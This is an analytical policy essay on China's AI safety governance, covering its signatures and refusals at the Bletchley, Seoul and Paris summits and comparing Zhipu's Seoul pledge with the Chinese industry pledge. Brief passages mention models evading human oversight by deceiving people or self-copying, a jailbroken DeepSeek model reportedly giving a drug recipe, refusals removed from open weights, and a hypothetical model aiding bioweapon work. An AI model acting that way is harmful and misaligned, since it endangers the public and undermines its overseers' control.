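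CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in discussions with foreign safety institutes. At its launch, it proposed that the UN should be the central platform for AI governance, with the institutes exchanging methods and discussing common risks. It also wanted scientists and governments to agree on "red lines" for AI and to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. The launch document differs slightly between languages. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version asks only for early warnings about them. A threshold might eventually require a developer to stop, which a warning would not necessarily do. CnAISDA's name also puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese.

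The doubts about CnAISDA concern what it can do. When Singer and colleagues published their study in June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no budget, staff or research teams of its own, and its website existed only in English. Britain's institute, by comparison, had about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* called CnAISDA "not even a concrete organization" because it had no secretariat or executive body. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later article by the same team, notes that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency, had publicly confirmed the government's backing. Singer and his co-authors still regarded CnAISDA as a platform for engagement and thought it lacked the means for significant independent work.

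In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs expected the new world AI organization to replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. The CnAISDA network was still active around the 2026 World AI Conference, when Zhao described it in a Tsinghua notice as a platform for dialogue with safety institutions worldwide.

Triolo thinks China's AI safety work is spread across a network whose parts increasingly specialise, so foreigners have been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. For example, the Shanghai laboratory builds the tools for testing advanced models, while groups in Beijing define which risks to test for. He concedes that there is little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to an Alibaba or DeepSeek model before its release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve one.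 The laboratory also develops models, so it would be testing its competitors.

### Why both accounts can be true

Singer and colleagues conclude that CnAISDA is "a passport to important conversations" for the party's leaders, and that the government probably supports it mainly because it wants to take part in those conversations. They also conclude that the association gives the advisers who built it a platform for "their authentic concern for frontier AI risks". The English-only website fits the leaders' purpose. The advisers' long record of warnings is hard to explain as diplomacy, especially since some of the warnings came before there was any institute to join.

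The two motives can also support each other. An official who wants China to have a say in international AI governance needs people whom foreign scientists will trust, and a scientist who has worried about AI for years is more convincing than a diplomat. This work also raises the scientist's standing in China. Singer and colleagues see signs in Xi's 2025 remarks that the group around CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership. If so, China could have joined international discussions to gain influence and then come to share some of the concerns raised there.

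The same division may explain why Graylin and Triolo left one conference with such different impressions. Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories treat safety as a matter of compliance and give little priority to the risk of losing control of AI. Triolo reports a major change in thinking. Graylin was describing developers and regulators, while Triolo was mostly describing the institutes that test and study models. Graylin also notes that some of those institutes are paying more attention to loss of control.

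If we attribute every act of concern to the scientists and every act of self-interest to the diplomats, no evidence could count against combining the two explanations. A more useful test is whose view prevails when reducing a risk would slow Chinese companies or give up something that Beijing wants. The AI Frontiers article's provisional answer is that frontier safety is "a secondary priority to AI development and economic growth". A government could hold that view and still be sincerely worried, as most governments with AI companies presumably are.

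### What each account predicts

Only cases where the three accounts predict different behavior can test them, which rules out much of China's best-known conduct. The clearest example is its signing of the Bletchley Declaration, which all three accounts predict because the text excluded nobody, imposed no binding obligations and dealt with catastrophic risk.

China's response to a declaration is more informative when joining would mean giving something up. In November 2023, 45 countries joined a US-led declaration on the military use of AI, but China did not. Analysts cited in Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* thought that Beijing preferred multilateral discussion to limits on its military options. This preference fits the diplomatic advantage explanation best, although Beijing could also object that Washington had written the text.

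Whether Chinese companies keep their safety pledges matters mainly for the explanation that China is concerned about risk, because Beijing's argument about open and exclusive processes is about states. A broken pledge would not prove much by itself. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul Commitments had fulfilled them, but also that compliance was patchy worldwide. How officials respond to a company that breaks its pledge would be better evidence of whether they care about the risk.

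WAICO's budget and voting rules should be better evidence of China's motives than the speeches. Training courses for developing countries fit every explanation, because they widen access to AI, win China diplomatic support and can include lessons on safety. China's willingness to meet with Washington doesn't help distinguish the explanations either. It is more useful to watch whether China makes cooperation on safety conditional on access to chips, and whether a channel for reporting accidents survives the next round of export controls.

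The last column of the table gives the conduct that fails to separate the accounts.

| | Openness account | Advantage account | Concern account | Fails to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Which declarations China signs** | Signs texts from open processes, even costly ones, and refuses those from exclusive groups, even harmless ones | Signs when the text is cheap and brings influence; refuses limits on its own military or companies | Signs texts on severe risk even when they limit China or come from governments it distrusts | Signing a broad, non-binding statement such as Bletchley |
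| **Whether companies carry out their promises** | No clear prediction | Companies publish what helps their reputation or sales, and officials do not press for more | Companies set risk thresholds and publish test results, and officials press those that do not | Signing a pledge; patchy compliance like that of foreign companies |
| **How WAICO is built** | Any state may join on equal terms, and China has no special powers | China dominates the money, staff and agenda; programmes promote Chinese products and joint positions at the UN | Money and expert staff go to testing models, reporting incidents and limiting dangerous systems | Training for developing countries; general language about safety |
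| **How China behaves in talks with Washington alone** | Negotiates as an equal, then takes proposals to the UN for others to change or reject | Ties cooperation on safety to chips and company listings, and stalls when controls tighten | Keeps safety channels working during disputes and shares information about dangerous incidents | Agreeing to hold talks; calling for human control of AI |

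## Declarations China's government signed and those it did not

China was able to sign the Bletchley Declaration because Britain invited it to the summit, a decision the British government spent weeks defending. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, confirmed in September 2023 that China would be welcome, during a row over alleged Chinese spying in Parliament. He argued that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations, HuffPost UK reported. Iain Duncan Smith, a former leader of the governing Conservative Party, wanted to exclude China because it was not part of the "free world".

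The week before the summit, the former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, that she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation to China and that he should withdraw it, according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. She expected China to ignore whatever it agreed to because of its "cavalier attitude to international law" (quoted in The Independent). Recent events gave the critics some support. Britain had barred China's Huawei from its 5G network and had joined its allies in blaming Chinese state-backed hackers for a wave of attacks through Microsoft's email software in 2021, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023).

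Sunak answered that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power, Henshall reports. His technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, compared AI to climate change, which countries cannot deal with alone, according to NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023).

The government eventually invited China to some of the summit but apparently not all of it. This compromise makes China's record harder to interpret, because a missing signature may mean that China refused to sign a text or that nobody offered it one.

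### What China signed on the first day

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the declaration on 1 November 2023. They included Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria as well as the United States and its allies, but not Russia. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories are especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mention "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might pursue something other than what its makers wanted.

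The declaration asks for much less than this language might lead one to expect. Its agenda has two parts:

- The signatories will identify risks that they share and build a common scientific understanding of them.
- Each will develop its own policies in response, and they will work together "as appropriate", while accepting that national approaches may differ.

They also resolve to support an international network of safety research and to continue their discussions. They encourage developers to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The text does not require any government to test a model, report an accident or stop a release, and China could probably have kept every promise in it without changing any domestic rules.

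In passages that suited Beijing, the signatories welcome policies that help developing countries build AI capacity, the subject China took to the UN the following year. The text's several references to human rights suited it less. Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher whom Henshall interviewed, pointed out that China's use of computer vision for surveillance at home was "somewhat counter to the values" in many of the international agreements it signs. China's willingness to accept the human rights language suggests that it did not expect anyone to hold it to the details.

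### Wu Zhaohui's speech

Wu, the vice-minister who led the delegation, told the opening session that the world should "establish a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). He said AI must always remain under human control. He also called for countries to share AI knowledge, Reuters reported. Bill Drexel, the Washington analyst, heard two disagreements with the United States in the speech. One was Wu's claim that all nations have a right to develop AI, which Drexel took as a reference to the chip controls. The other was Wu's defence of releasing models openly. China benefits from this practice, but some people in the West had begun to question it because anyone can misuse an open model.

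Wu took much of the speech from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which makes it weaker evidence of concern about AI. One sentence in the Initiative, quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), encourages the use of AI "to prevent AI risks" and calls for greater "technological capacity for AI governance". Wu repeated it in nearly the same words. (MIRI is an American research institute that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction.) The speech shows that Beijing was content to repeat its position on human control in front of Western governments, but it reveals little about how Chinese officials reacted to the arguments they heard at Bletchley.

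According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), the delegation openly promoted the Initiative and asked for developing countries to have more say in AI governance. The promotion had some success, as the British chair's summary of the summit names the Initiative alongside other countries' efforts. An article on the Chinese foreign ministry's website, *We will work with global community on AI*, later presented the summit and the Initiative side by side.

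MIRI counts the Bletchley Declaration among its promising signals. The signal is modest, because China took on no specific duty and received a place at the first summit of its type and publicity for its own proposals. Drexel thought that joining the discussion might also give China time to work on its own AI. Bletchley hardly tested the British critics' prediction that China would be an unreliable partner, since a government can't easily break a promise this general.

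### The second day, without China's name

On 2 November Sunak announced a more demanding agreement, under which governments and companies would work together to test new models before release. The UK government's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, Britain and the European Union. It also lists ten companies or company divisions, none of them Chinese.

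The governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They planned to invest in their own ability to test, work toward shared methods and, when it was safe, share results with other countries where a model would be deployed. All of this was voluntary and qualified by phrases such as "depending on their circumstances", but it gave governments fairly concrete tasks, which the previous day's declaration had not.

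Wu was still at Bletchley. According to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not*, his ministry said on 3 November that he had attended a ministerial meeting the day before, although Britain had not listed China among the participants and Wu was missing from the official photograph. It is hard to establish which meeting he attended, because the UK government's official programme (2023) had two running in parallel. Sunak convened a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Donelan met her "international counterparts" to agree next steps.

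Wu may well have attended Donelan's meeting, since a vice-minister for science was a more natural guest for her than for Sunak. However, the academic commentary *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) places him at closed-door meetings of government leaders. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) includes official summaries of that day's roundtables, but they name only the chairs, so they don't show which meeting he attended.

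It is easier to say why China is missing from the testing statement. The evidence mostly points to exclusion:

- On 1 November, before the testing talks took place, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden said that some sessions were for "like-minded countries working together" and might not be appropriate for China.
- When a reporter asked Sunak why China had not been invited to discuss testing, he did not dispute the premise. He said it had been right to invite China to some parts of the summit, according to Sandle, Coulter and colleagues, who covered it for Reuters.
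- The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) explains that the participants agreed the plan "in recognition of their existing close partnership", a description that could not have included China.

Some evidence suggests that China chose not to sign. China's science ministry declined to tell Reuters why China had not agreed to the testing proposal, though it could have usefully complained that Britain had shut China out. Reuters also mentions speculation that China did not support the agreement, and that Wu was too junior for the group. Both could be true even if Britain excluded China, since Britain may have done so partly because it expected a refusal. On balance, China's absence from the testing statement shouldn't count as a decision by Beijing.

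The ministry's reserve suggests that Beijing objects more to restrictions on technology than to exclusion. The testing group excluded China but withheld no technology from anyone, and the ministry only told reporters to ask the British for details. This evidence is weak, because the Chinese delegation had just gained entry to the summit and had good reason to be polite to its host.

### The Seoul documents

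The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced three main texts, each signed by a different group. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu, signed the Seoul Commitments. On 21 May, a small group of leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration, which has an annex on safety research. A larger group of ministers issued a statement the next day. China's government signed neither the declaration nor the ministers' statement, but only its absence from the ministers' statement is really informative.

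Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) shows. The same governments had agreed the testing statement at Bletchley. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 national governments as participants. Half of them, including India, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine as well as China, did not sign the declaration, so China's absence from the signatories needs no special explanation.

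The ministers' text had many more signatories. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists the European Union and 27 countries, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Of the 20 national governments on the list of participants, only China's did not sign. Eight other countries signed without being on that list, so the organizers don't seem to have been strict about who could join.

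The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, says that Chinese officials attended in person and took part in that day's talks on AI safety. It doesn't say why China did not sign or whether anyone asked it to. Given who else signed, China most likely had the opportunity and declined.

The ministerial statement went further than Bletchley on severe risks. The signatories recognised that a model could pose such a risk if it gave meaningful help to non-state groups trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They agreed to work on shared thresholds for when a model's abilities become severely dangerous unless the developer adds safeguards. Governments were to develop proposals with companies and researchers before the following summit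 in France. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* adds that the signatories intended to make their frameworks for managing AI risk compatible.

A Chinese company had accepted thresholds in the Seoul Commitments the day before. That pledge lets each developer set its own limits, whereas the ministerial statement began a process that might eventually have given foreign governments a say over which Chinese models count as dangerous. Beijing may have disliked that prospect even though the statement was not binding.

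The delegation may simply have lacked the authority to agree to the text, or Beijing may have objected to wording unrelated to severe risk. China also held its first official AI dialogue with Washington that month, and its officials may have preferred to keep their position open. No public evidence supports any of these explanations, or the idea that China rejected the thresholds in particular.

### The network of AI safety institutes

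The Seoul leaders also agreed to launch an international network of AI safety institutes, according to *AI Seoul Summit* (Computer Weekly, 2024). The annex to their declaration, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), acknowledges the Bletchley testing statement in its opening paragraph. The plan for the network thus came from the same eleven parties that met without China in 2023.

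China's lack of a national institute therefore explains only part of its absence from the network. From the beginning, China had been outside the group that planned the network, so founding an institute earlier might not have been enough to get it in. That political obstacle remained after CnAISDA gave China an institute.

The network fits Beijing's complaint that a few countries write rules for everyone, since it began as an exclusive group and its work could influence how the rest of the world tests AI. Yet China's 2026 statements about "small circles" focus on supply chains and chips. Beijing may not mind a testing group that does it no harm, or it may still have hoped to join and not wanted to offend its members.

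### Paris and New Delhi

The positions were reversed at the Paris summit in February 2025, where China signed the statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI and the United States and Britain declined to.

 eWeek gives the total as 60 countries, with Australia, Canada, India and Japan among them. The signatories made a non-binding pledge to make AI sustainable for people and the planet, and to ensure that it is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

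A spokesperson for the British prime minister said that Britain signs only what is in its national interest. At the summit, Vice President JD Vance complained about Europe's "excessive regulation" and warned other countries against associating with "authoritarian" governments, which eWeek understood as a reference to China. Britain had started the series of summits to discuss catastrophic risk, so its refusal is a reason not to treat a missing signature as proof that a government is unconcerned.

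China's signature in Paris was well timed. The pledge required nothing specific, and signing it made China appear more cooperative than the two governments that had led the work on testing without it. Beijing can also say that it joined a broad and open process, as it always claims to do. Concern about severe risks played little part in the signing, because the pledge covers safety only in general terms.

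China, the United States and the United Kingdom all reportedly signed the final declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The table below omits it because a text that all three could accept does little to show which explanation for China's conduct is right.

### The cases compared

| Text | Convener | China invited? | China signed? | Severe risk named? | What signatories took on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
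| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes, "catastrophic" harm | Shared research and separate national policies |
| Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | Britain | Apparently not | No | Yes, including national security risks | Plans to test models and share results |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | To the summit, but not among the leaders who signed | No | Mostly general language | Closer cooperation, with an annex on safety research |
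| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Yes, and took part in the talks | No | Yes, weapons and loss of oversight | Work on shared risk thresholds |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | France | Yes | Yes | General language | A broad pledge on inclusive and sustainable AI |

The table supports the advantage account less than it first appears to. China signed the two texts that committed governments to the least and did not sign those that gave them practical work. It also did not sign the US-led declaration on military AI in November 2023, which might have limited its armed forces. But a group that did not include China wrote two of the three unsigned texts in the table, which leaves one probable refusal in the summit record, the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

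The openness account does not easily explain that refusal. Countries from several continents signed the statement, China attended the talks, and the text did not restrict anyone's access to technology. China had signed at Bletchley, which Britain also hosted, so an objection that Britain and South Korea controlled the drafting would not by itself explain why it refused in Seoul. Explaining both decisions by openness would require evidence that the Seoul text was negotiated less openly than the Bletchley one, and the official documents contain none.

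The concern account also fits the evidence poorly, at least for 2024. If worry about severe risks had been guiding the government, a statement on biological weapons and loss of human oversight should have been among the easiest for it to sign. A defender could reasonably reply that Chinese officials became much more specific about these dangers in 2025 and 2026, so the May 2024 decision shows only that the scientists had not yet persuaded them. Even then, the summits do not support the concern account, because the Paris statement was not another test of whether Beijing would sign a text on these dangers.

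The advantage account explains the Seoul refusal best, since shared thresholds could have given rivals some influence over Chinese companies. But the statement only promised further work, so China could have signed it and resisted any actual threshold later. It took roughly that approach at Bletchley, where it joined a process whose outcome was unknown. The account therefore holds only if Beijing saw more danger in the word "thresholds" than the text strictly justified.

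Signing a stricter text would also not necessarily have shown that China's government was worried about AI's risks. Drexel told Henshall that China might push for tough international safety rules to slow the United States if its leaders decided that export controls had made it impossible to keep up.

Nobody knows whether China would have joined the testing group in 2023, because Britain reserved the agreement for its close partners. Wu had asked for a system of testing and assessment the day before, and China already required safety assessments of public chatbots. Testing itself would therefore not have put Beijing off, though sharing results and methods with Washington might have. Beijing never had to accept or refuse in public, and the governments that most doubted China's sincerity gave up their best early chance to find out whether it was sincere.

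## What Zhipu and the Chinese industry alliance promised

On 21 May 2024, the Chinese company Zhipu promised to decide in advance how much risk from its models would be intolerable, and to withhold any model it could not bring below that level. The next day, China's government did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement. Seven months after Zhipu's promise, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge that resembles the Seoul pledge Zhipu had joined but omits the promise to withhold a model. What either pledge shows about Beijing's views depends on how the companies came to sign it and exactly what they promised.

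### How Zhipu came to sign

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the 16 original signatories. Nine were American, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two were from South Korea, two from the United Arab Emirates, and one each from Canada, France and China.

The organizers had wanted more Chinese companies to sign. Singer reports that they approached some before the summit, after realising that a pledge would achieve little without developers from the world's second AI power. He doesn't name the companies or say how they answered, but he warns against assuming that they were uninterested. Some may have run out of time, or preferred to wait for a signal from Beijing. Distance probably wasn't the obstacle, since the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* (2024) mentions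 "top companies" among the Chinese participants who came to Seoul in person.

Zhipu's own reasons are mostly a matter of guesswork. In the British press release, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that artificial general intelligence could transform many aspects of life, and that developers therefore had a duty to align AI with human values. Any of the 16 companies could have given this reason. Zhipu may also have had a commercial motive. Singer ranks it third in China among companies that sell language models to businesses, and these customers presumably like a supplier with a reputation for safety. The South China Morning Post's headline, *China's Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft* (2024), named Zhipu alongside Google and Microsoft.

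No public statement shows whether Chinese officials approved the signature. A Chinese company would probably hesitate to join a British government scheme that its own government opposed, so Zhipu may at least have checked that nobody objected. The press release also includes praise from the scientists Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi. Zeng wanted companies' and countries' risk thresholds to be "interoperable". Neither man was likely to endorse something that Beijing had condemned. This evidence suggests that officials tolerated the signature, but not that they requested it.

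If anyone in government disapproved, Zhipu has not obviously suffered for it. When the company listed its shares in Hong Kong, Beijing's city government celebrated in *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026), which presents the listing as proof that the capital is at the front of the AI race.

Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul Commitments in February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic, according to MLex (2025). MiniMax makes chatbots with distinct characters and models that handle several kinds of media. 01.AI is an open-source developer founded by Kai-Fu Lee, a former executive at Google and Microsoft. Both had already signed the Chinese Industry Commitments. In December 2024 Zhipu was the only company that had signed both pledges, so there are now three.

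Signatories had promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, but the British government added the new names on 7 February, only three days before the summit opened. Either the two Chinese companies had frameworks almost ready or they did not expect anyone to hold them to the deadline. AI Frontiers later found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled its promises, which makes the second explanation more likely.

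The list then stopped growing. As of June 2026, the page hosting the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had last been updated on 7 February 2025. It listed 20 signatories, three of them Chinese, but not Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei or Tencent.

### How the alliance's pledge came about

All five companies did sign the Chinese Industry Commitments, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) dates to 24 December 2024. Neither the AIIA nor CAICT has published a detailed account of who drafted the text or how much the companies changed it.

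The Chinese drafters had almost certainly read the Seoul Commitments, since Singer finds similar and sometimes identical language in the two documents. For example, companies promised in Seoul to report their models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses, while the Chinese signatories promise clear information about a model's "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". They also had foreign readers in mind, since they call self-discipline "key to earning the trust of the global community".

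AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, gives the text and the 17 names:

- **Internet companies:** Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Tencent and Volcano Engine, which is part of ByteDance
- **Younger model developers:** 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu
- **Older AI specialists:** 4Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime
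- **Hardware and security companies:** Huawei and 360
- **State-owned telecoms groups:** China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom

Concordia AI calls this the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken. The signatories include most of the country's leading developers, but not Moonshot, a start-up that Singer says has a model rivaling OpenAI's o1. The alliance described the 17 as the "first" companies to sign, so it presumably expected more to follow.

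After the announcement, CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on matters such as how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing, so that it could compile good practices for the industry. It also encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods and referred them to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic.

A company could refuse CAICT's request for a report without breaking any law, but it would be taking a risk. Concordia AI describes CAICT as central to China's AI standards and safety evaluations as well as to company pledges, so CAICT may later test the company's model or help write the standards that apply to it. This gives the state some leverage over companies even though the pledge is formally voluntary.

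In July 2025 CnAISDA issued a slightly expanded version of the pledge. AI Frontiers found marginally more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks, and considered DeepSeek's absence from this "second round" conspicuous. A reader objected in a comment on the article that the new document was a plan for future work and that companies had not yet signed it. If so, DeepSeek's absence means little.

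### The two texts compared

The comparison below uses the Chinese pledge of December 2024 and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Red-teaming means trying to make a model fail or misbehave. A model's weights are its trained parameters.

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | Chinese Industry Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment and red-teaming** | Assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training; use internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Manage risks throughout development and deployment; red-team models before release or update, with priority to reasoning and to fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
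| **Thresholds for intolerable risk** | Set them, explain how, give specific examples and monitor how close a model comes | Set "realistic safety risk baselines", which the text does not define |
| **Promise not to develop or deploy** | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the thresholds | None |
| **Model security** | Protect unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders | Protect data, test infrastructure for weaknesses and prepare for incidents; take "appropriate" measures when releasing open-source models; no mention of weights |
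| **Transparency** | Publish how the promises are being carried out, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive details; give trusted bodies more | Disclose safety measures, and tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and potential risks |
| **Internal responsibility** | Assign roles and sufficient resources | Name a leader responsible for safety and set up specialised teams |
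| **Outside scrutiny** | Explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all"; encourage them to report flaws | Accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", with no procedure |
| **Publication deadline** | A safety framework by the summit in France | None in the text; CAICT later asked for details by 15 March 2025 |

The two pledges are similar on everyday safety management, and the Chinese one is sometimes more specific. For example, it calls for a named leader and lists measures against data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data. Singer also points to its line on open-source models, an area where Chinese developers are especially competitive.

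The main difference is that a company that kept the Seoul promise would eventually have to give up a product that was too dangerous, while a company could keep every Chinese commitment and still release everything it built. Concordia AI likewise finds that the Seoul text puts more emphasis on critical risk thresholds. Singer suggests that the Chinese government saw red lines as too restrictive because it wanted AI to revive the economy and did not want to frighten an industry still recovering from the government's crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic.

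The Seoul promise is weaker than it looks because each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. A company may also change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. A developer that never wanted to stop could set the threshold very high, although it would have to defend that choice to its critics.

Under the Seoul text, companies are also to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and they may give those governments details that they withhold from the public. For Zhipu, the government to consult would be China's, and the company did not agree to answer to the British or South Korean government by signing.

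Zhipu's promise also says that thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". China did not sign the ministers' statement or join their work on shared thresholds. If it had joined and that work had produced an agreement, Zhipu would have had reason to follow it. Because China stayed out, Zhipu kept more freedom to choose its own limits.

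### A test finds help with a biological weapon

Suppose a company is about to release a model, and a red team finds that the model gives an amateur serious help in making a biological weapon. It explains steps the person could not have worked out alone and corrects their mistakes.

Under the Seoul Commitments, the company would go through roughly these steps:

1. It compares the result with the threshold that it should already have published. The Commitments do not mention biological weapons, so the company must have decided for itself that this is a severe risk and how much help is intolerable.
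2. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company adds safeguards. It might train the model to refuse such questions, and tighten security so that nobody steals the weights.
3. It tests the model again with the safeguards in place. It may continue development or release the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold.
4. If no safeguard is good enough, it must not release the model, and must stop developing it if development itself poses the intolerable risk.
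5. It tells the public how it carried out the process, but can leave out the dangerous details and share them with its home government instead.

The third step is the hardest to get right because people often find ways around a model's refusals. Singer mentions that an earlier DeepSeek model was easy to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring its rules, and reportedly gave one user a recipe for methamphetamine. The problem is worse when a company publishes a model's weights, because users can retrain the model to remove its refusals and the company cannot recall the copies. A safeguard that works well in an online chatbot may therefore fail the Seoul test for an open model.

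Under the Chinese Industry Commitments, the red team might not have looked for this danger. Signatories must red-team a model before release, but the text focuses on the model's general abilities and on fields such as education, finance and healthcare. It does not list biology.

Once the team has found the problem, the company must follow its own process for identifying and reducing risks. If its "baseline" covers biological weapons, the result presumably counts as a failure, but the text contains no required response to one. The company must also inform the public of potential risks, for instance in the model's documentation, and take "appropriate" measures if it plans an open-source release. A responsible company might see this as a reason to withhold the model, but another could add a filter, publish a warning and release it, and it would be hard to show that the company had violated its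 commitments.

The July 2025 version narrows the gap slightly, but it still has no rule for when a company must stop developing or deploying a model. It calls for companies to assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios", a phrase that would cover biological weapons fairly well.

Chinese law does not obviously fill the gap. Public chatbots must pass the registration process, which Concordia AI describes as testing for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. A regulator would surely object to a chatbot it knew could help make a pathogen, but the routine tests may not reveal that ability.

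Zhipu has signed both pledges. A company that has done so can satisfy the Chinese pledge by doing what it promised in Seoul, but the Seoul commitments require more than the Chinese pledge does.

### Convergence or a substitute

Singer sees the alliance's decision to write a new pledge, instead of encouraging its members to sign the existing one, as a route to convergence. In his view, China often prepares to join an international effort by launching a domestic project in the Communist Party's own language, because a policy idea has more lasting legitimacy in China if people can trace it to Chinese roots. He cites the Global AI Governance Initiative, which preceded China's signature at Bletchley.

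MiniMax and 01.AI fit this pattern well. They signed the Chinese pledge in December 2024 and the Seoul pledge in February 2025, less than two weeks after Singer suggested that more Chinese companies might sign it. CAICT also recommended American safety frameworks as models, which suggests that it wanted Chinese practice to resemble foreign practice rather than form a purely national alternative.

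Zhipu fits the pattern less well because it signed abroad first. A larger problem is that 14 of the 17 companies never signed abroad at all. They can tell foreign customers that they have made safety commitments much like those of Google or OpenAI, without promising to withhold a dangerous model or publish a safety framework by a fixed date. On this reading, the domestic pledge substitutes for the Seoul commitments, letting companies adopt the convenient parts of the text without joining a scheme led by Britain and South Korea.

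No company from any country has joined the Seoul Commitments since the Paris summit. The lack of new Chinese signatories seems to support the view that the Chinese alliance's pledges are a substitute for the Seoul Commitments, but it may show only that the scheme lost momentum. The Paris summit gave severe risks much less attention than Seoul had, and companies that had not signed by then had little to gain from joining the twenty that had.

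The missing threshold promise is better evidence, because the drafters borrowed freely from the Seoul text. They wanted, or at least accepted, common practice on testing, transparency and internal management, but they left out the one promise that could have forced a company to abandon a model. "Partial convergence" describes this better than either reading alone. The alliance could have copied the promise into a wholly Chinese document, so the omission probably had more to do with the burden it would place on companies than with who organised the Seoul scheme.

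Beijing may not have ordered the omission. Companies that compete by releasing open models quickly had their own reasons to dislike thresholds, and CAICT may have dropped the promise in order to get 17 signatures. Without earlier drafts, we can't tell whether the state or the companies were more reluctant.

### When a signature is evidence about the state

Zhipu's pledge covers only Zhipu's models and doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, although people who discuss "China's" safety pledges often count it alongside the government's signature at Bletchley. How much we can infer about the state from a company's signature depends mainly on whether the state asked for it and whether the state acts when a company breaks its pledge.

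By this standard, Zhipu's signature in Seoul is weak evidence of what Beijing wanted. Two foreign governments sought it, other Chinese companies stayed away, and China's own delegation did not sign the related ministers' statement the next day. Naver's and Samsung's signatures are stronger evidence of what South Korea's government wanted, because that government co-hosted the summit and announced the pledge. Zhipu's signature shows at most that Chinese officials did not mind enough to prevent it, or perhaps did not pay much attention.

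The Chinese Industry Commitments are considerably better evidence. A state institute led the alliance behind them, announced them and asked for reports, and two of the signatories belong to state-owned groups. It is reasonable to infer that the industry ministry wanted companies to have safety teams, test their models and disclose more. The ministry may also have been trying out future rules, as it may have done with the alliance's earlier pledges.

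The ministry is one part of a large government, so its backing does not show that China's top leaders shared its priorities. State involvement can also make a signature less informative about the company. If refusing CAICT would have been awkward, DeepSeek's signature reflects CAICT's influence more than DeepSeek's own fear of dangerous AI. As far as anyone knows, no Chinese official pressed Zhipu to sign in Seoul, so its signature is better evidence about the company than about China.

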